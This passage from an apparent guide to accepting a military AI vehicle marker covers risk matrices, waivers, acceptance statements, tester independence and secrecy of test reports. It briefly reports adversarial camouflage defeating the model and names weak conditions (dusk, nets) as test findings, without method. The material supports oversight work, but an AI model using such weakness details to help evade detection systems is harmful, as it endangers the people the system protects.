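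The standard distinguishes the initial risk, the target risk that the programme manager plans to reach, and the event risk of a particular configuration during a particular test or fielding. An authority must take care not to accept the target risk by mistake. For example, if the supplier promises to deliver a model that performs better at dusk by spring, a unit that deploys in January will still have the current one.

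American programmes once used the term "residual mishap risk". According to slides from NDIA, a defence industry association, the standard dropped the term because a 2007 policy required someone to accept the risk before any people or equipment were exposed to it. An early trial flight therefore needs its own risk acceptance, even if engineers are still working on the safeguards.

Under JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence still bases approval on residual risk, which it defines as how severe a risk would be if the controls were in place "and working as intended". Suppose the control for missed vehicles is an analyst who also looks at the video. If that control works as intended, the risk nearly disappears, but in the test with planted errors, the analysts failed to catch four-fifths of them. The record should show the rating with and without each control, and the test result that justifies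 the difference.

### Estimated, unestimated and untested

For some risks, the army has a figure for how often the marker fails. For others, it knows how the marker fails but not how often. There are also conditions in which nobody has tested the marker.

| Risk | What the army knows | Entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles missed in dust or at dusk | The marker found 24 of 40 | 60% detection, plausibly 46% to 73% |
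| False alerts on a quiet road | 398 false and 97 correct alerts in 20,000 images | About four alerts in five are false where vehicles are this rare |
| Misses that the analyst also overlooks | Analysts overlooked 40 of 50 planted misses | About 80%, for those analysts |
| Paint that hides a truck | Three of 20 patterns worked | Known to be possible, frequency unknown |
| Netted vehicles | Nothing | Not tested, and the crew can't avoid them |
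| Snow, other cameras | Nothing | Not tested, use forbidden |

Three successes in 20 attempts with paint show only that the attack is possible. The entry could easily have misstated this as a rate of 15%, but how often the attack will happen depends on the enemy.

JSP 936 also requires any model for real use to come with information on its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses. A risk owner who wants to reuse the model elsewhere must first be satisfied that this information is good enough to understand the risk. Where great uncertainty remains, risk owners must explain the resulting risks to everyone involved in operating the system.

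### Why "not tested" must not become "low"

A risk register usually has a column for the level of risk, and someone has to put a word in it. For netted vehicles, the tempting word is "low", because the register contains no record of the marker missing one. But zero failures in zero trials is not a good result. Turned round, the zero-failure rule gives the highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence, with n successes in n trials:

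1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is 10% for 29 trials, 26% for ten and 63% for three. It approaches 100% as the number of trials approaches zero, so without a test the marker might miss every netted vehicle.

There is also some reason to expect poor results on netted vehicles. The army did not film them because they are rare and hard to arrange, and the supplier probably had the same difficulty when it collected training video. Conditions missing from the test are therefore more likely than others to be missing from the training data.

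The army can sometimes limit the damage from an unknown rate if it knows how common the condition is. If the marker finds a share R of ordinary vehicles, and a share q of all vehicles are netted, its overall detection rate must lie between:

(1 − q) × R and (1 − q) × R + q

If the system's success rate on vehicles without nets (R) is 97.2% and the share of vehicles under nets (q) is 2%, its overall success rate is between 95.3% and 97.3%. Not knowing how it performs on vehicles under nets therefore hardly affects the average. If the enemy puts half its vehicles under nets, the range widens to between 48.6% and 98.6%, so the entry should state the assumed share.

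The register should list only those untested conditions that the unit could plausibly meet in the approved use, because untested conditions are endless and a register full of them would be useless. The army can group the rest and forbid them, as it does with snow. Each listed condition should have its own entry, marked "not tested" and given a severity, because people can often judge how bad a failure would be without knowing how likely it is.

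### The severity and probability matrix

MIL-STD-882E rates each risk by combining the severity of the possible accident with its probability. The current edition seems to be the 2012 text as amended by Change 1, which a catalogue entry, GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists as the latest change. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a local safety supplement from May, still cites the standard.

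In the 2012 text, a catastrophic accident could kill someone, disable them totally and permanently, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital. A marginal one could cause someone to miss a day's work, and a negligible one causes less harm. Probability ranges from "frequent" (likely to occur often in the life of an item) to "improbable" (so unlikely that one can assume it may never occur).

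| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

"Low" appears only in the last column of the risk matrix. If missing a vehicle could lead to a death, the risk cannot be low, however improbable the miss, so a project that records netted vehicles as a "low" risk has misread the matrix.

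The matrix has one more level, "eliminated", for hazards that can no longer occur. The Department of Defense does not let programmes assign this level on the basis of doctrine, training or warnings. A rule against flying over snow therefore leaves the hazard in the register, because people may forget the rule. The standard ranks safeguards from most to least effective: a design without the hazard, a design that reduces it, an engineered feature that interrupts the accident, a warning, and finally signs, procedures and training. Software that will not run above 1,500 metres would be an engineered feature, while the marker's present message is only a warning. For catastrophic and critical hazards, programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone.

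To rate the marker's weakness at dusk, suppose that patrols ask the analysts about a road at dusk 200 times during a deployment, and that an enemy vehicle is there ten of those times. The marker misses about 40% of such vehicles and the analysts overlook about 80% of the misses, so they would wrongly report a clear road about three times (10 × 0.4 × 0.8). If one in 50 of these false reports leads to a death, that is about one death in every 16 deployments.

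The severity is catastrophic. For a single deployment, "remote" (unlikely but possible) seems the right probability, and the risk is serious. Over ten deployments the chance of at least one death is nearly half, so "occasional" is at least as defensible, and the risk is high. The two ratings describe the same marker and differ only in the number of deployments counted. Both depend on the figure of one in 50, which is a guess. The record should state these assumptions next to the rating so that readers can challenge them.

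### Who signs for which risk

A risk's rating determines who may accept it. *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), the Department of Defense's engineering instruction, assigns safety risks to three levels of official. JSP 936 does the same for ethical risks, which it also rates by likelihood and impact.

| Level | United States: safety risk | United Kingdom: ethical risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | High: acquisition executive of the service or the department | Critical and severe: Second Permanent Under Secretary or, by exception, ministers |
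| Middle | Serious: programme executive officer | Major: a defence-wide body such as the investment committee |
| Local | Medium and low: programme manager | Moderate and minor: the budget-holding organisation |

The rows aren't equivalent, because a system can be safe for its users and still raise a severe ethical risk, for instance by selecting people for surveillance. The American titles may be out of date, since the services have been reorganising their acquisition posts.

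Large risks go to a senior official because that person can delay the deployment, pay for more tests or decide that the need justifies the danger, and has less personal interest in the project. Senior officials seldom understand the model better than the project's engineers do. A programme manager answers for cost and schedule, yet may accept medium risks without anyone else's agreement. For serious and high risks, a user representative of comparable rank to the signatory must also agree. The engineer who documents the ratings works for the programme manager, so someone outside the programme should check ratings near the line between medium and serious.

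Splitting a risk into smaller entries is another way to keep it away from senior officials. Ten separate hazards that each have a 1% chance of killing someone during a deployment may all look remote, but together they have a nearly 10% chance of doing so. The authority should ask for the total risk as well as the separate entries.

British projects should also record why they chose AI over existing technology for any AI component with major or higher risk, and have the governance chain agree to the reasoning. The board of each budget-holding organisation must give the Second Permanent Under Secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. A board has little to base that statement on without good risk records from its projects.

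### Where the matrix fails for a learned model

The matrix works well for a pump because the manufacturer has records of thousands of identical pumps, so engineers know roughly how often they leak. A newly trained model has no such history. The Department of Defense calls determining the failure probability of a single function in any software "difficult at best" and doesn't allow programmes to base the estimate on historical data.

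Learned models make the difficulty worse, partly because their tests produce an error rate that looks like the probability the risk matrix needs. The standard generally treats "improbable" as less than one in a million. Showing that would take about three million trials without a failure, and the army has tested 400 vehicles. Even with enough evidence, the army would need to state the unit in which it counts the probability, such as images or days of operation. At 20,000 images a day, an error that occurs once in a million images occurs every 50 days on average, so it is not improbable over the life of the system. The standard requires programmes to document their numerical definitions of probability, and a reviewer should check these definitions first.

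The probability scale is also worded separately for a single item and for a whole fleet. The army should rate both, because 200 laptops running the same AI model share its errors, whereas pumps wear out one at a time.

For software, the standard replaces probability with the software's degree of control. Control and severity determine how much analysis and testing the programme must do. If the programme leaves any of that work undone, it must record the level of risk that the standard sets, whatever anyone believes about the software. For an accident that could kill, the levels are as follows.

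| Control | Example | Required work | Level if incomplete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acts with no chance of safe intervention | Munition that selects and strikes a vehicle | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test in depth | High |
| Acts, but an independent safeguard has time to step in | Munition with an effective abort | The same | High |
| Someone else must complete the command, with redundant safeguards | Gun that an officer must fire | The same without the code | Serious |
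| Only informs a decision | Vehicle marker | Analyse requirements and architecture; test in depth | Medium |

This is the best precedent for recording untested conditions, because missing evidence leads to a stated level of risk instead of a blank entry. It still doesn't fit learned models well, because analysing the munition's code reveals almost nothing about which vehicles it will strike. On a strict reading, the required analysis is therefore incomplete and the risk is high, whereas on a lax reading the analysis counts as done once someone has read the code. An authority should insist on the strict reading until the project offers a substitute for the analysis, such as a much larger test.

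The marker's place in the last row also depends on how the analysts work. If they see only the images it has marked, the project should treat it as having more control than its label suggests, because roads in the unmarked images will look empty to them.

A revision may eventually deal with some of this. A speaker at an NDIA conference in 2023 said that the standard had no guidance on AI or machine learning and was under revision. According to later NDIA slides, a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard by 2024, and the Air Force was to prepare an edition F if the group recommended one. No edition F appears to be public yet.

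Until there is better guidance, a project can enter a range of probabilities instead of one, and send the risk to whoever must sign for the highest risk level in that range. For the marker at dusk, that means treating the risk as high. Project managers may complain that this sends too many risks to senior officials, who will then sign without reading. But the project can lower the rating by filming more vehicles at dusk or by forbidding patrols to rely on dusk reports, and either is more useful than debating whether the probability counts as "remote".

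### Missed criteria, missing tests and waived rules

An exception needs its own record because each departure from a requirement raises different doubts. Suppose the vehicle marker has three of them.

| Field | Criterion missed | Test not run | Rule waived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What | Laptops had to complete nine of ten 12-hour shifts without a restart and completed seven | No flight filmed vehicles under nets | Army rules require a full security assessment before use |
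| Why | They overheated | The nets arrived after the last flight | The assessors are free in eight weeks and the unit leaves in two |
| Effect on use | The boxes disappear for five minutes at each restart | Nobody knows how many netted vehicles the marker finds | The laptops may have security faults that nobody has found |
| Safeguard | Spare laptop; analyst searches the whole frame meanwhile | Nobody may report a road clear on the marker's output alone | Laptops stay off the headquarters network |
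| Owner | Project engineer | Trials officer | Unit's security officer |
| Signatory | Accepting authority | Accepting authority | Head of army information security |
| End date | 90 days, with new fans | 120 days, after a trial with nets | 60 days |

The owner must close the exception, and the signatory accepts it in the meantime. If a project gives both jobs to one person, nobody has a reason to ask why the fix is late.

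A missed criterion at least comes with a measurement. Laptops that complete nine shifts in ten in the long run would still complete seven or fewer in a ten-shift trial about 7% of the time, so the result could be bad luck, but the engineer has found a cause and should fix it. The army must keep the original criterion in the record. If someone changes "nine of ten" to "seven of ten" after the trial, the record will no longer show an exception even though the laptops still overheat.

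When a test is missing, the most important thing to record is the reason. It may be innocent, such as nets that arrived late. But if the supplier refused to allow the test, or the team cancelled it after two bad flights, the army has learned something unfavourable about the marker, and the record should include it. "No effect expected" isn't an acceptable entry for the effect on use, since the test was meant to find out what that effect was.

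A waiver removes a duty but doesn't change the system, so any risk the rule addressed remains. The record must therefore name the rule, what it was meant to prevent, and who had the power to waive it. An accepting authority can accept a system that fails one of the authority's own criteria, but it can't waive another body's rule, and nobody in the army can waive a treaty. In the United States, a Pentagon board can waive testing rules, so a programme may be allowed to reach acceptance without evidence that the accepting authority still needs. Under JSP 936, British projects should plan from the start how they will agree deviations and waivers.

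Safeguards have drawbacks too. With the laptops off the network, analysts must retype each vehicle's position, and 30% of their reports already reach the commander late. If retyping raises that to 40%, the chance of a timely warning before a convoy arrives falls from 46% to about 40%. The entry for the waived rule should mention this drawback, because a commander who reads only "laptops stay off the network" will think there is none.

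It is safest for permission to use the marker to lapse on the end date unless someone renews it. Then, if the exception is forgotten, the use stops instead of becoming permanent. The record should also count renewals, because an exception that the same official has extended four times is a permanent feature of the system and the authority should judge it as one.

### Forms of qualified acceptance

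Armed forces already have ways to approve systems conditionally when the evidence is incomplete. In the US Army, materiel release is the decision that equipment is safe, suitable and supportable enough to issue to soldiers. In a conditional release, the Army issues equipment that hasn't yet met every requirement, with a list of conditions and a plan for meeting them. An older Army regulation, AR 700-142, provided for conditional releases and their later conversion to full release.

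The U.S. Army's *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery* announced a policy that has since replaced this process for all Army programmes and gives the decision to portfolio acquisition executives, the officials responsible for delivering the equipment. Anyone planning a conditional release should check which forms the new policy keeps. Giving these executives the decision makes it faster, but they also have the strongest reason to see the conditions as minor, so a written list of the conditions becomes more important.

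British military aviation uses a "clearance with limited evidence" when the usual evidence is incomplete. American government departments have long used an "authorisation to operate" for computer systems. A senior official accepts the security risk, commonly until a stated date, and an accompanying list sets out known weaknesses and deadlines for correcting them.

An AI acceptance can borrow from each. The Army's conditional form separates the first permission from the later conversion, so someone has to show that the project met the conditions. The aviation label describes the evidence behind a restriction. "Cleared by day only" could mean that the marker failed at night or that nobody tested it then, but an analyst who also sees "limited evidence" knows to be more alert than the restriction alone would suggest. The army can take the expiry date from computer security, which suits a system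 whose surroundings change even if its software doesn't.

These forms are written as if closing one gap leaves the rest of the system unchanged. New fans won't affect what the marker recognises, but retraining it on netted vehicles may also change its results in clear daylight. A condition such as "find 90% of netted vehicles within 120 days" should therefore also require the supplier to repeat the daylight test. Otherwise, retraining could fix the known weakness but introduce another that the army doesn't notice.

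### What the GAO survey found

In October 2026 the congressional auditor GAO published a report on how Pentagon AI projects handle risks. According to KJZZ's public radio story *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, GAO surveyed ten officials about ten projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, six principles that cover areas such as oversight, verification and monitoring. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

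The survey is weak evidence about the Pentagon as a whole. The department has more than 300 AI projects, and ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes the ten in the survey as selected cases. Even in a random sample, six out of ten would be compatible with a true share from about 26% to 88%. The survey also relied on officials' own accounts rather than tests. Some projects were at an early stage, when not knowing about later monitoring is more excusable, and most had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets.

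The figure of six may be good news, because a team can record the risks it has identified and find someone to sign for them. A report of no risks may mean that the team did not look. The survey would be more useful to an accepting authority if it showed how many of those risks had an owner, a tested safeguard and a signature.

The four projects with unaligned requirements show how a project can depart from a principle without recording an exception. The Pentagon issued the tenets in a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that a memo isn't a department instruction. A project that isn't strictly obliged to follow a principle can ignore it without a waiver, which leaves no record of the choice. An authority can prevent this by writing the principles it cares about into the project's requirements, so that any departure has to be recorded as an exception with a name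 and a date.

Few people are available to help projects with this. The Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's implementation plan remained incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The working council for such questions didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they faced in that period. The department agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing, but had done neither by 22 October.

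The most worrying result for acceptance is that three officials didn't know about monitoring, though the sample is small. Projects often list monitoring as the safeguard for a risk that they couldn't test. If the people building a system don't know whether anyone will monitor it in service, the authority should rate the risk as if there were no monitoring.

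## Writing the acceptance statement

By this stage the accepting authority has a configuration record, test results, a lawyer's note, a comparison with unaided analysts, and lists of risks and exceptions. The acceptance statement is a short record of the authority's decision and the limits of that decision. An analyst who joins the unit next year may read nothing else, so a limit that appears only in an annex will have little effect.

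### Claim, evidence and argument

The authority can use an assurance case to sort these papers. A claim is something that must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence is what someone has observed, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, starts every case from the claim that, "while operating within its defined scope", the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life.

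That claim is too broad to check directly, so the army would divide it into smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | Argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The unit has the marker that the testers used | Fingerprints of both model files | Different files would in practice have different fingerprints |
| It finds at least 90% of vehicles in clear daylight | 350 of 360 detected | The test flights resemble the unit's flights, and the lower bound is above 90% |
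| Analysts do better with it | 82 vehicles in three hours, against 67 in 11 hours | The same analysts worked both ways on comparable video |
| The law permits this use | A lawyer's note | Analysts use the boxes to count traffic, not to select targets |
| The remaining risks are acceptable | Risk and exception records | An official with the power to accept them judges that the need justifies them |

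According to Richard and colleagues, claims without evidence give confidence with no basis, and evidence without claims comes from unfocused testing. If the army has both but the argument is unsound, the mistake is easy to overlook because the file looks complete. For example, if all the daylight flights took place over grassland and the unit works in towns, the argument in the second row would fail, even though the 350 detections would still be accurate evidence.

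Sorting by claim can also reveal gaps between specialists' checks. In an example from Kapusta and colleagues, security testers check a robot for ordinary software flaws and a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Both approve it, but neither has checked whether an altered image could make it move dangerously. If the case had to include the claim "an enemy cannot easily mislead the robot's vision", someone would have noticed that no evidence supported it.

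The framework lets each organisation choose its methods, roles and acceptable levels of performance and risk, so a case can be complete and still lenient. The people who write the case also usually want the authority to accept it. The authority could ask an outsider to write the best argument against each claim before it reviews the case. Kapusta and colleagues call a system "assured" once the relevant people have enough confidence in the main claim and have accepted the case for it. The word therefore partly describes people's opinions, so the authority shouldn't count it as further evidence.

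### The parts and the rules that ask for them

Existing rules call for most parts of a good statement, but those rules are spread across several documents. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), also known as DoD Instruction 5000.98, requires test reports to include conditions and limitations. For major programmes, section 4171 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* also requires a separate opinion on whether the testing was adequate. The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 separates what projects must do from what they should do. Paragraph numbers below refer to JSP 936.

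| Part | What the authority writes | Rule or guide that asks for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Configuration | Exact model, settings and hardware | Paragraphs 162 and 175 |
| Permitted use and users | Task, unit and required training | Paragraph 58, for uses and who answers for them |
| Approved ODD | Conditions that a user can check | Paragraph 177 |
| Criteria, results and bounds | Counts for each group of conditions | Paragraph 76; U.S. Department of Defense |
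| Adequacy of the tests | The testers' own finding | Paragraph 173, as a "should"; U.S. Code, for major programmes |
| What nobody tested | Conditions that the unit could meet | U.S. Department of Defense, as test limitations |
| Legal finding | The use that the lawyer examined, and any conditions | Paragraphs 47 and 48 |
| Risks and exceptions | The largest ones, with end dates | Paragraphs 75, 82 and 88 |
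| Uses not accepted | Uses that someone might otherwise assume | Not in JSP 936 |
| Signatory | A named post | Paragraphs 58, 88 and 102 |
| Dissent | Who disagreed, and why | Not in JSP 936 |
| Expiry | A date | Not in JSP 936; Richard and colleagues recommend expiry conditions |

Paragraph 48 requires projects to tell the relevant people about any controls that keep the use of a system lawful, so recording a legal condition only in the lawyer's file doesn't meet this requirement.

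The army should include the three parts that JSP 936 doesn't require: a list of refused uses, a record of disagreements and an expiry date. Without a list of refused uses, a reader can't tell whether the authority considered use at dusk and rejected it or never thought about it. The ministry wants people of every rank to feel safe discussing problems with an AI system, but later readers won't know about a disagreement unless someone writes it down. The directive comes closest to an expiry date in paragraph 75, which suggests time limits as one way to constrain a system's behaviour. Richard and colleagues go further and propose that, where nobody can produce evidence, organisations should set conditions under which an approval expires and make someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

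### A poor statement and a full one

A busy official might write this:

> The vehicle marker met the 90% requirement; accepted.

The sentence is true, but it would allow a unit to use the marker at dusk, install a retrained model under the same name or send the boxes to a munition. A reader would probably expect a 90% rate in service, but 90% was the pass mark for a test in which nine in ten vehicles appeared in clear daylight.

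A full statement takes about 300 words:

> Acceptance of the vehicle marker, release 2.3
>
> 1. I accept this system for marking vehicles in drone video. Only analysts who have passed the marker course may use it, and they decide what to report.
> 2. They may use it in clear daylight (visibility above five kilometres, sun at least ten degrees above the horizon), from 300 to 1,500 metres above desert, grassland or snow-free towns.
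> 3. I do not accept use in dust, at dusk or at night, over snow, with another camera, or to select targets.
> 4. Nobody may report a road clear on the marker's output alone. In a trial, analysts overlooked 40 of 50 vehicles whose boxes testers had removed.
> 5. The army required detection of 90% of test vehicles. In clear daylight, a group named in the test plan, the marker detected 350 of 360 (97.2%; lower 95% bound about 95%, assuming independent detections). In dust or at dusk it detected 24 of 40.
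> 6. The test team found the tests adequate to support use in clear daylight only. It tested no vehicles under nets.
> 7. These results apply to the model file, laptop, camera and 0.3 threshold in configuration record 14.
> 8. The legal adviser found that this use needs no weapons review. The finding does not cover target selection.
> 9. The main remaining risk is a missed vehicle that endangers a patrol. I accept it because analysts found 82 vehicles with the marker and 67 without it.
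> 10. I accept overheating laptops until 1 March 2027 and the missing test on nets until 31 March. The head of information security has waived the security assessment until 30 January.
> 11. The trials officer dissents, because analysts cannot know whether vehicles are under nets.
> 12. Permission ends on 31 May 2027, or earlier if an exception runs out without renewal.
>
> Director of Army Intelligence Programmes, 1 December 2026

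The statement begins with "I accept" because "the system is accepted" would not show who decided. Permissions and prohibitions come before results because an analyst needs them every day and may stop reading after the fourth paragraph. The statement defines clear daylight by visibility and the height of the sun because a crew can check both before take-off.

The statement omits the overall score of 374 out of 400 because that score depends on how much of the test video happened to show clear daylight, and a reader who saw 93.5% might apply it to dusk. The statement gives counts as well as percentages so that someone else can recalculate the bound. It also records that the test plan named clear daylight as a group, because a group picked after the results were known would need fresh trials.

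The phrase "assuming independent detections" is needed because detections of vehicles filmed together may succeed or fail together. Suppose the 360 daylight vehicles came from 36 clips of ten, with the same similarity within clips (0.3) that pulled the bound for the whole test just below 90%, too low to support the general claim. The effective number of vehicles would be 360 / 3.7, or about 97, and the lower bound would fall from about 95% to between 92% and 93%, which would still support the daylight claim.

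Paragraph 8 reports what the lawyer found about one use. The lawyer didn't examine every use, so "The marker is lawful" would be too broad, and an officer could quote it when proposing to send the boxes to a targeting cell.

Restricting the marker to clear daylight also changes who may sign. Under the earlier assumptions about dusk patrols, undetected vehicles would cause about one death in every 16 deployments. If the marker misses 10 vehicles in 360 (about 3%) instead of 40%, and nothing else changes, the figure falls to about one in 225. That fits "remote" better, so the risk is serious rather than high, and a less senior official may accept it. Netted vehicles could make the true figure worse, which is one reason to print the trials officer's dissent. The authority responds to the dissent by forbidding anyone to report a road clear from the marker's output alone and by setting a deadline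 for the missing trial.

Paragraph 10 uses two verbs because the director does not have the authority to grant the waiver. The waiver also expires four months before the main expiry date, so analysts must stop using the marker on 30 January unless the head of information security renews the waiver.

### Sentences that claim too much

Writers tend to use general adjectives when they describe robustness, legality and suitability. In each pair below, the army could defend the second sentence with evidence it has.

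| Subject | Overreaching | Supportable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robustness | The marker copes with bad weather. | In dust or at dusk, the marker detected 24 of 40 vehicles. |
| Robustness | The marker resists deception. | Testers without access to the model hid a truck with three of 20 paint patterns. |
| Legality | The marker complies with international law. | The legal adviser found that marking vehicles for analysts needs no weapons review. |
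| Legality | The munition is lawful because it is 95% accurate. | The munition wrongly selected 5% of civilian vehicles in the test; the legal review is not complete. |
| Suitability | The marker makes analysts more effective. | In one trial, analysts found 82 vehicles with the marker and 67 without it, and sent five more false reports. |
| Suitability | A human checks every result. | Analysts noticed 10 of 50 planted misses. |

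The supportable sentences report in the past tense what happened in a particular test or review, while most of the overreaching ones attribute a permanent quality to the system. Rewriting each sentence in the past tense is a useful editing habit because it helps the writer check whether there is a test or review to report.

An acceptance decision is about the future, however, so the authority has to make some predictions. It can write "I expect similar results over towns in the north, because their streets and traffic resemble those in the test". A local officer could then challenge that reason. Accurate sentences can also mislead by omission. For example, "The marker detected 350 of 360 vehicles in clear daylight" would be misleading in a brochure that left out the result for dusk.

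### Keeping the testers' finding separate

The authority should copy paragraph 6 word for word from a finding that the testers have signed. American law protects this separation for major programmes. Section 4171 of the U.S. Code requires the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to give one opinion on whether the testing was adequate and another on whether the results confirm that the items "actually tested" are effective and suitable for combat.

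A good result can come from an inadequate test. If the marker had found 12 out of 12 vehicles at dusk, the score would be 100%, but the lower 95% bound would be only about 78%. Adequacy also depends on the claim. The 40 vehicles in dust or at dusk were too few to support a pass but plenty to show a failure. An authority who receives only a verdict on performance can't tell whether the test was adequate for the claim.

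The law also stops senior officials from rewriting the finding. Congress must receive the Director's report on a programme "with precisely the same content" as the version that went to the Secretary of Defense, though the Secretary may attach comments. Section 139 of the same title of the U.S. Code makes the Director independent of the officials who buy weapons and lets the Director take views straight to the Secretary without anyone's approval. The heads of the armed services can comment on the Director's annual report in an appendix. This is close to a recorded dissent, except that the officials are disagreeing with the tester. If their comments arrive late, the Director may publish without them and note the omission.

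The Department can sometimes field a major system before the final production decision. If it does, the law still requires the Director to send leaders the same report, with its independent finding, as soon as practicable afterwards.

The F-35 fighter shows how a finding and a decision can differ. According to Defense Daily, the Director's office reported serious shortcomings in the aircraft a month before the Department decided on full-rate production. The Department went ahead, and a watchdog group later obtained a redacted copy of the report through a records request. The approval may have been reasonable despite the known faults, since the armed forces needed the aircraft and production has its own costs. Because the testers had written their own report, outsiders could see that the decision-makers had been warned.

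A person who writes both the finding and the decision has a reason to soften the finding until the decision looks obvious. Separate documents make it easier to be honest. The testers can write "the tests were inadequate for dusk", and the authority can still write "I accept use at dusk for two weeks because the unit has no other way to watch the road". Testers may be too cautious about risk because they don't answer for delay. That is a good reason for someone else to make the decision, but not for that person to edit the finding.

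Writing separate findings takes staff. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), a Military Times article on the audit behind GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), reported that in May 2025 the Secretary ordered the Director's office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. The office was back up to 45 by that September. It oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 a year later, though some of those it dropped had finished testing or ended. As of February 2026 it covered only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track pathway. GAO concluded that the staff cuts make weapons more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but it didn't identify a case where this had happened.

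The vehicle marker is far too small for the American law to cover. The army can still copy the arrangement by having someone outside the project write and sign a one-page finding. The contractor's staff should take no part in it. American law keeps them out of the operational tests of major weapon systems, except in jobs they would also do in combat.

### When another unit or an ally takes over the system

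Suppose a mountain brigade sees the marker and asks for a copy. Someone could copy the model to a memory stick in a minute, and the brigade would have the software without its limits.

When a transfer takes place, the UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 requires the receiving officer to accept the risk and the outgoing officer to make sure that the new organisation has properly established who is accountable (paragraph 102). Information on the model's weaknesses must also reach the new risk owner before the model is reused, even if someone retrains it first (paragraphs 165 and 166).

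The brigade can reuse the test evidence, but the original acceptance doesn't cover it. If its laptops hold the same model file and its drones carry the same camera, the 350 daylight detections are relevant to its flights over grassland, but not over snow, which the statement excludes. Its analysts haven't taken the course, its patrols may rely on road reports far more often, and its own officer has to sign for the risk. The brigade therefore needs a new statement that cites the old results and explains how its situation differs. When the context of use changes, paragraph 58 also requires the ministry's staff to check again who controls the system and who answers for it.

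Limits are less likely to be overlooked if engineers attach them to the software. The installer could run only when the acceptance statement is present, and the start screen could show the permitted conditions and the expiry date. Reports based on the marker's output also reach people who never see its screen. Paragraph 40 requires documents and images to state clearly that AI helped to produce them. An analyst could add a line such as "vehicle marker used, clear daylight; vehicles under nets not tested", so that a commander who reads "12 trucks" also learns what the count might have missed.

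The ministry's rule is stricter when Britain uses an ally's AI than when it shares its own. When Britain shares its AI, the responsible officer *should* be satisfied, as far as possible, that the partner's use would fit British policy. When Britain uses a partner's AI, the officer *must* be satisfied that it meets British policy, and needs a Statement of AI Ethics Assurance. The difference is understandable, since Britain controls its own use but can't supervise an ally's. The acceptance statement sent with an exported system may therefore be Britain's only means of restraining how the ally uses it. The statement should identify which limits come from test results and which come from British policy or law, because an ally might lawfully make a different choice about the second kind but would still have to deal with a 60% detection rate at dusk.

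### What secrecy prevents

An enemy who read the full statement would learn to move at dusk and put nets over trucks, so the army has good reasons to restrict it. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's rules, a model built on classified data takes at least the classification of those data, and combining a lot of data may raise it further. But restricting the statement can keep people who need to know the system's limits from learning them. Analysts without clearance for it will use the marker without knowing its weaknesses, and an ally may receive the model with only half of the test report.

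When people can't see everything, the ministry's answer is to give them sufficient understanding in another way. The army could write three versions of the statement. The full version would go to the authority, testers and investigators. A user version, at the same classification as the laptops, would contain every limit an analyst must obey but leave out the successful paint patterns. A public version could state the marker's purpose, that analysts decide what to report, that a lawyer reviewed the use, whether the testers found the tests adequate, and when the permission expires.

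American law similarly requires an unrestricted version of the test director's annual report to Congress if the report is classified or otherwise controlled (section 139 of the U.S. Code). The latest, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), came out in March. On 30 July 2026 the Director restricted access to 25 years of these unclassified reports to readers with a military access card, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

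POGO, a group that monitors the US government, argued that the removal appears to break the law, because a second statute requires the Pentagon to post such reports to Congress on a public website. It also found that the Pentagon had removed the links but the files were still reachable on 17 August, and it published its own copies. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported at the end of August that a senator and a representative had written to the Secretary to demand an explanation.

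The Pentagon's worry is reasonable in principle, since many harmless facts can add up to a sensitive one and AI makes them easier to combine, but it is a weak reason for withdrawing old reports. Any serious adversary has had up to 25 years to download them, and their authors wrote them for the public. The argument is better suited to future reports, where officials could leave out the details that reveal most when combined. Officials also took the reports offline briefly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but gave news organisations printed copies.

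Removing whole reports harms acceptance as well as public debate. An allied officer, a smaller agency or a researcher can no longer easily check whether a supplier's claims match the testers' findings. Congress still receives the reports, but voters and outside engineers can't tell whether it acted on them.

### Objections to long and narrow statements

Few soldiers read long documents, and a 40-page statement would make its most important limit hard to find. These are good reasons to separate the statement from the assurance case and put permissions first. The full statement above takes about two minutes to read. An analyst on shift may need only a card with four lines: clear daylight, below 1,500 metres, no snow, never report a road clear from the marker alone. The remaining paragraphs are for the next authority, the lawyer who reviews a change, and the investigator after an accident. JSP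 936 supports this division, since it calls for explanations suited to different groups.

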